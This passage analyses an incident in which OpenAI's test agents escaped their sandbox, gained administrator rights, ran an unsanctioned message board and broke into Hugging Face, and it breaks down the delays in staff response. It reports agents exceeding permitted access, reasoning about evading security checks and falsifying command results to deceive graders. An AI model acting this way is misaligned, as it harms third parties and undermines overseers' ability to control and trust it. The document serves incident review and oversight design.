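| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the internal service they share |
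| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents brings the service down. Staff open a security incident and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract secret information from a Hugging Face server |
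| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert at 12:03. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
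| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

Staff responded quickly to the outage, opening the security incident at 19:50 on 5 July and bringing a rebuilt service online by 01:16 the next morning. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

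One OpenAI team had noticed the message board in late May, and the staff who handled the alert on 27 June had traced activity to it. Yet OpenAI says that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. Like a server that has not received the latest permissions, those leaders lacked information that others in the company already had.

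### Four parts of the delay

With an after-the-fact audit, the time between a harmful event and an effective response is

e + u + d + s

where e is the time from the event to a signal that someone could notice, u the time from the signal to understanding what it means, d the time from understanding to a decision, and s the time from the decision until it takes effect. The earlier formula for trading alerts treated a person's response as a single delay, which here becomes u + d.

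The four warnings at OpenAI divide up like this, as far as its published times allow:

| Warning | Event to signal | Signal to understanding | Understanding to decision | Decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May sighting | Short, but not stated | Leaders still unaware after about 40 days | No decision reported | None |
| 27 June alert | At most 28 hours after agents gained administrator rights | Apparently the same day, but only in part | Apparently the same day: let the run continue | None |
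| 5 July incident | Nearly 9 days after agents gained administrator rights | Hours for the damage to the service; the board's importance missed | Hours | Rebuilt service online within 5 hours 26 minutes of opening the incident |
| 19 July alert | 8 days 7 hours after the first break-in | 12 to 36 hours to make the link with Hugging Face | At most 5 hours 34 minutes from alert to first stop | Up to 30 hours to block all new runs |

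The stop on 19 July came 8 days and 13 hours after the first break-in at Hugging Face, and 97 percent of that time had passed before the alert. The alert was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems that day, and staff did not at first connect it with Hugging Face.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Safeguards that refuse to help with hacking would have spoiled a measurement of hacking ability, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not necessarily have done so.

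The agents could have reported the attack. Some recognised that it was wrong and refused to take part. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person, and none in which an agent tried to. Some agents saw no way to do it. Giving agents a way to report problems would take little effort, though it is unclear how many would use it.

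### Two companies with half the story each

Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July was also a warning to OpenAI, but OpenAI did not recognise it until 20 July. That day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, learned that it had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk by OpenAI staff.

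Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. If the two companies had compared technical details when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, they might have made the connection up to three days earlier. This depends on when Hugging Face found the name, which OpenAI does not report.

At Hugging Face, about 58 hours passed between the first break-in and the last recorded action. It is unclear how much of that time came before detection, because the sources appear to disagree on the detection date. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week".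 Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend may have slowed the response.

One of the obstacles was another safety control, the safeguards on leading commercial AI models. They blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would usually take days, but does not say how long the refusals delayed it.

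Much of the attack had also ended before the lockout. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs but do not know why. The sharpest fall in activity may therefore have been unrelated to anyone noticing the attack.

### The decision to let a run continue

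The response to the 27 June alert is the clearest case of a delay that better detection would not have shortened. Staff knew which test was responsible and had seen that agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not explain their reasoning. Agents had gained administrator rights the day before, but OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on 5 July, so the staff may have thought the activity was odd but harmless.

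Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI halted the agents' activity on 5 July, but new agents found another way out after the restart. A quick stop doesn't help much if the people who approve the restart have missed part of the problem.

Acting in May might have made more difference. OpenAI says the research model behind the attack was trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply, and OpenAI believes that training reinforced the behaviour. If agents are still learning, a late response lets extra actions through and can also make later agents more likely to misbehave.

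### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI began stopping the tests before it knew about the connection with Hugging Face, which was sensible, because staff can pause a test without understanding everything it has done. But the agents were still active between the alert at 12:03 and the first stops at 17:37:

| Time on 19 July | What agents did in OpenAI's systems |
|---|---|
| 14:43 | Used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
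| 15:59 | Took full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | Created an administrator account |
| 17:34 | Solved one of the test's tasks as intended |

Staff deleted the administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, about eight hours after an agent created it. If they had paused the tests within an hour of the alert, probably none of the four events would have happened.

OpenAI took longer to carry out the decision than to make it. It had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by some point on 20 July. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the same family of research models, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut it down too. In Zhu and Wang's terms, the right verdict during those six days was "not stopped". The cause was an incomplete list of what was running, so a faster stop command would not have reached the missing version.

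### What faster propagation would have changed

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that slow propagation between machines played a large part. Even a delay of 23 minutes, as in the slowest Google key deletion, would have added little to the eight-day delay. Faster technical propagation could have shortened only s, and OpenAI's trouble there was mostly finding what to stop.

Most of e came from a lack of monitoring, and most of u and d came from human and organisational causes. One team's observation did not reach another team, on-call staff judged a warning to be minor, and two companies investigated the same attack separately. The closest equivalent to a propagation delay was the time it took for the people deciding whether to resume the tests to learn of the message board from those who had seen it. Faster servers cannot shorten that delay, but rules about who must be told of a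 warning can.

### Whether the agents took advantage of the delay

No source shows agents timing their actions to coincide with a delay in oversight. The attack on Hugging Face took place mostly over a weekend, but nobody reports that the agents chose the weekend. They found usable Hugging Face credentials on Friday morning and built on them over the following days.

Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for signs that agents were trying to avoid detection. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, usually because a check blocked their next step. They rarely reasoned about avoiding people. One agent considered keeping a method from the others because heavy use might lead to a fix. Wijk and colleagues thought a fix was unlikely in the time available. The agent was also considering how to avoid a response, rather than how to take advantage of a slow one.

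Agents tried to predict when the test system would restart their working environments, because they hoped a restart would help them cheat. They had little success and did not foresee the largest waves of restarts. When Hugging Face cut off their access, at least one agent mistook the errors for signs of an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover.

The agents were OpenAI's own programs breaking out of a test, and they attacked Hugging Face from outside. They acted deliberately, but the available evidence suggests they benefited from the delay in oversight by accident. Wijk and colleagues caution that their searches could have missed a few stronger examples.

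### Records that the agents could alter

An after-the-fact audit also depends on accurate records. The agents aimed to hide their cheating from the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the recorded result of a command in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them remained visible. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless OpenAI was referring to a different set of records.

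Saltzer and Schroeder already worried about altered records. Researchers now also test after-the-fact monitors with red teams that act as a misbehaving agent, because a monitor that catches ordinary mistakes may miss an agent that is trying to hide.

The amount of material also causes difficulties. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, at a computing cost of about $400,000. The agents made errors that the researchers took some time to catch. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

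### What OpenAI says its safeguards would have caught

OpenAI uses several safeguards in its public products that were absent from these tests. After the incident, it estimated what they would have done:

| Safeguard | OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests | Would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe |
| The instructions and surrounding software of its public products | Can cut agents' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100 |
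| Automatic review of risky actions by another model before they happen | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| The chain-of-thought monitoring it has now | Would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face |

The estimate for the filters is of little use here because ExploitGym requires hacking, so a filter that flags hacking would also have flagged the authorised work. The automatic review is more relevant because it is a blocking check and could have prevented dangerous actions however long staff took to respond. OpenAI describes both this result and the hundredfold reduction as preliminary.

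The estimate for the monitoring is probably optimistic, because for its investigation OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. These monitors should be good at spotting the same attack, but the next one may look different. An alert a day earlier would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not do so on 27 June.

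### Thirty minutes to pause a test

OpenAI has since set two 30-minute targets. Its monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full time, the activity continues for an hour after the monitor finds it, in addition to the time the monitor took to find it.

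An hour is a large improvement on eight days, but at the pace of 11 July, the agents would still take about 320 recorded actions in that time. They posted Hugging Face's credentials on the message board 26 minutes after the first break-in, so a response an hour after the break-in would have been too late to keep other agents from getting them. Responding within an hour can limit how far an intrusion spreads, but preventing the first theft requires an earlier warning or a blocking check.

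The more important change may be that, under the new rule, staff who are unsure about an activity need a good reason to let it continue. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a good enough reason to stop it.

OpenAI also plans to spend less time waiting for people to act. It is building a system that would end a test if the staff on call do not respond within a short time, and tools that can find and halt every run of a given test, agent or type of work. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. That would cut u and d to almost nothing, but every false alarm would stop legitimate work. OpenAI does not publish its monitors' false-alarm rate. Automatic shutdown is easier to justify for internal tests, where an unnecessary pause mostly wastes time and computing, than for an agent halfway through a customer's work.

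### Outside criticism

In the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and noted that the company learned of the break-in only about a week after it happened. Forlini also criticised the report for leaving out the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, and found it less technical than Hugging Face's account.

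Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". He asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog, Schneier on Security, why the US authorities were not prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

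OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post it published the same day it used "should" instead of "could". It is still reviewing how its staff handled the warnings. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response. Almost everything known about why OpenAI's staff acted late therefore comes from OpenAI.
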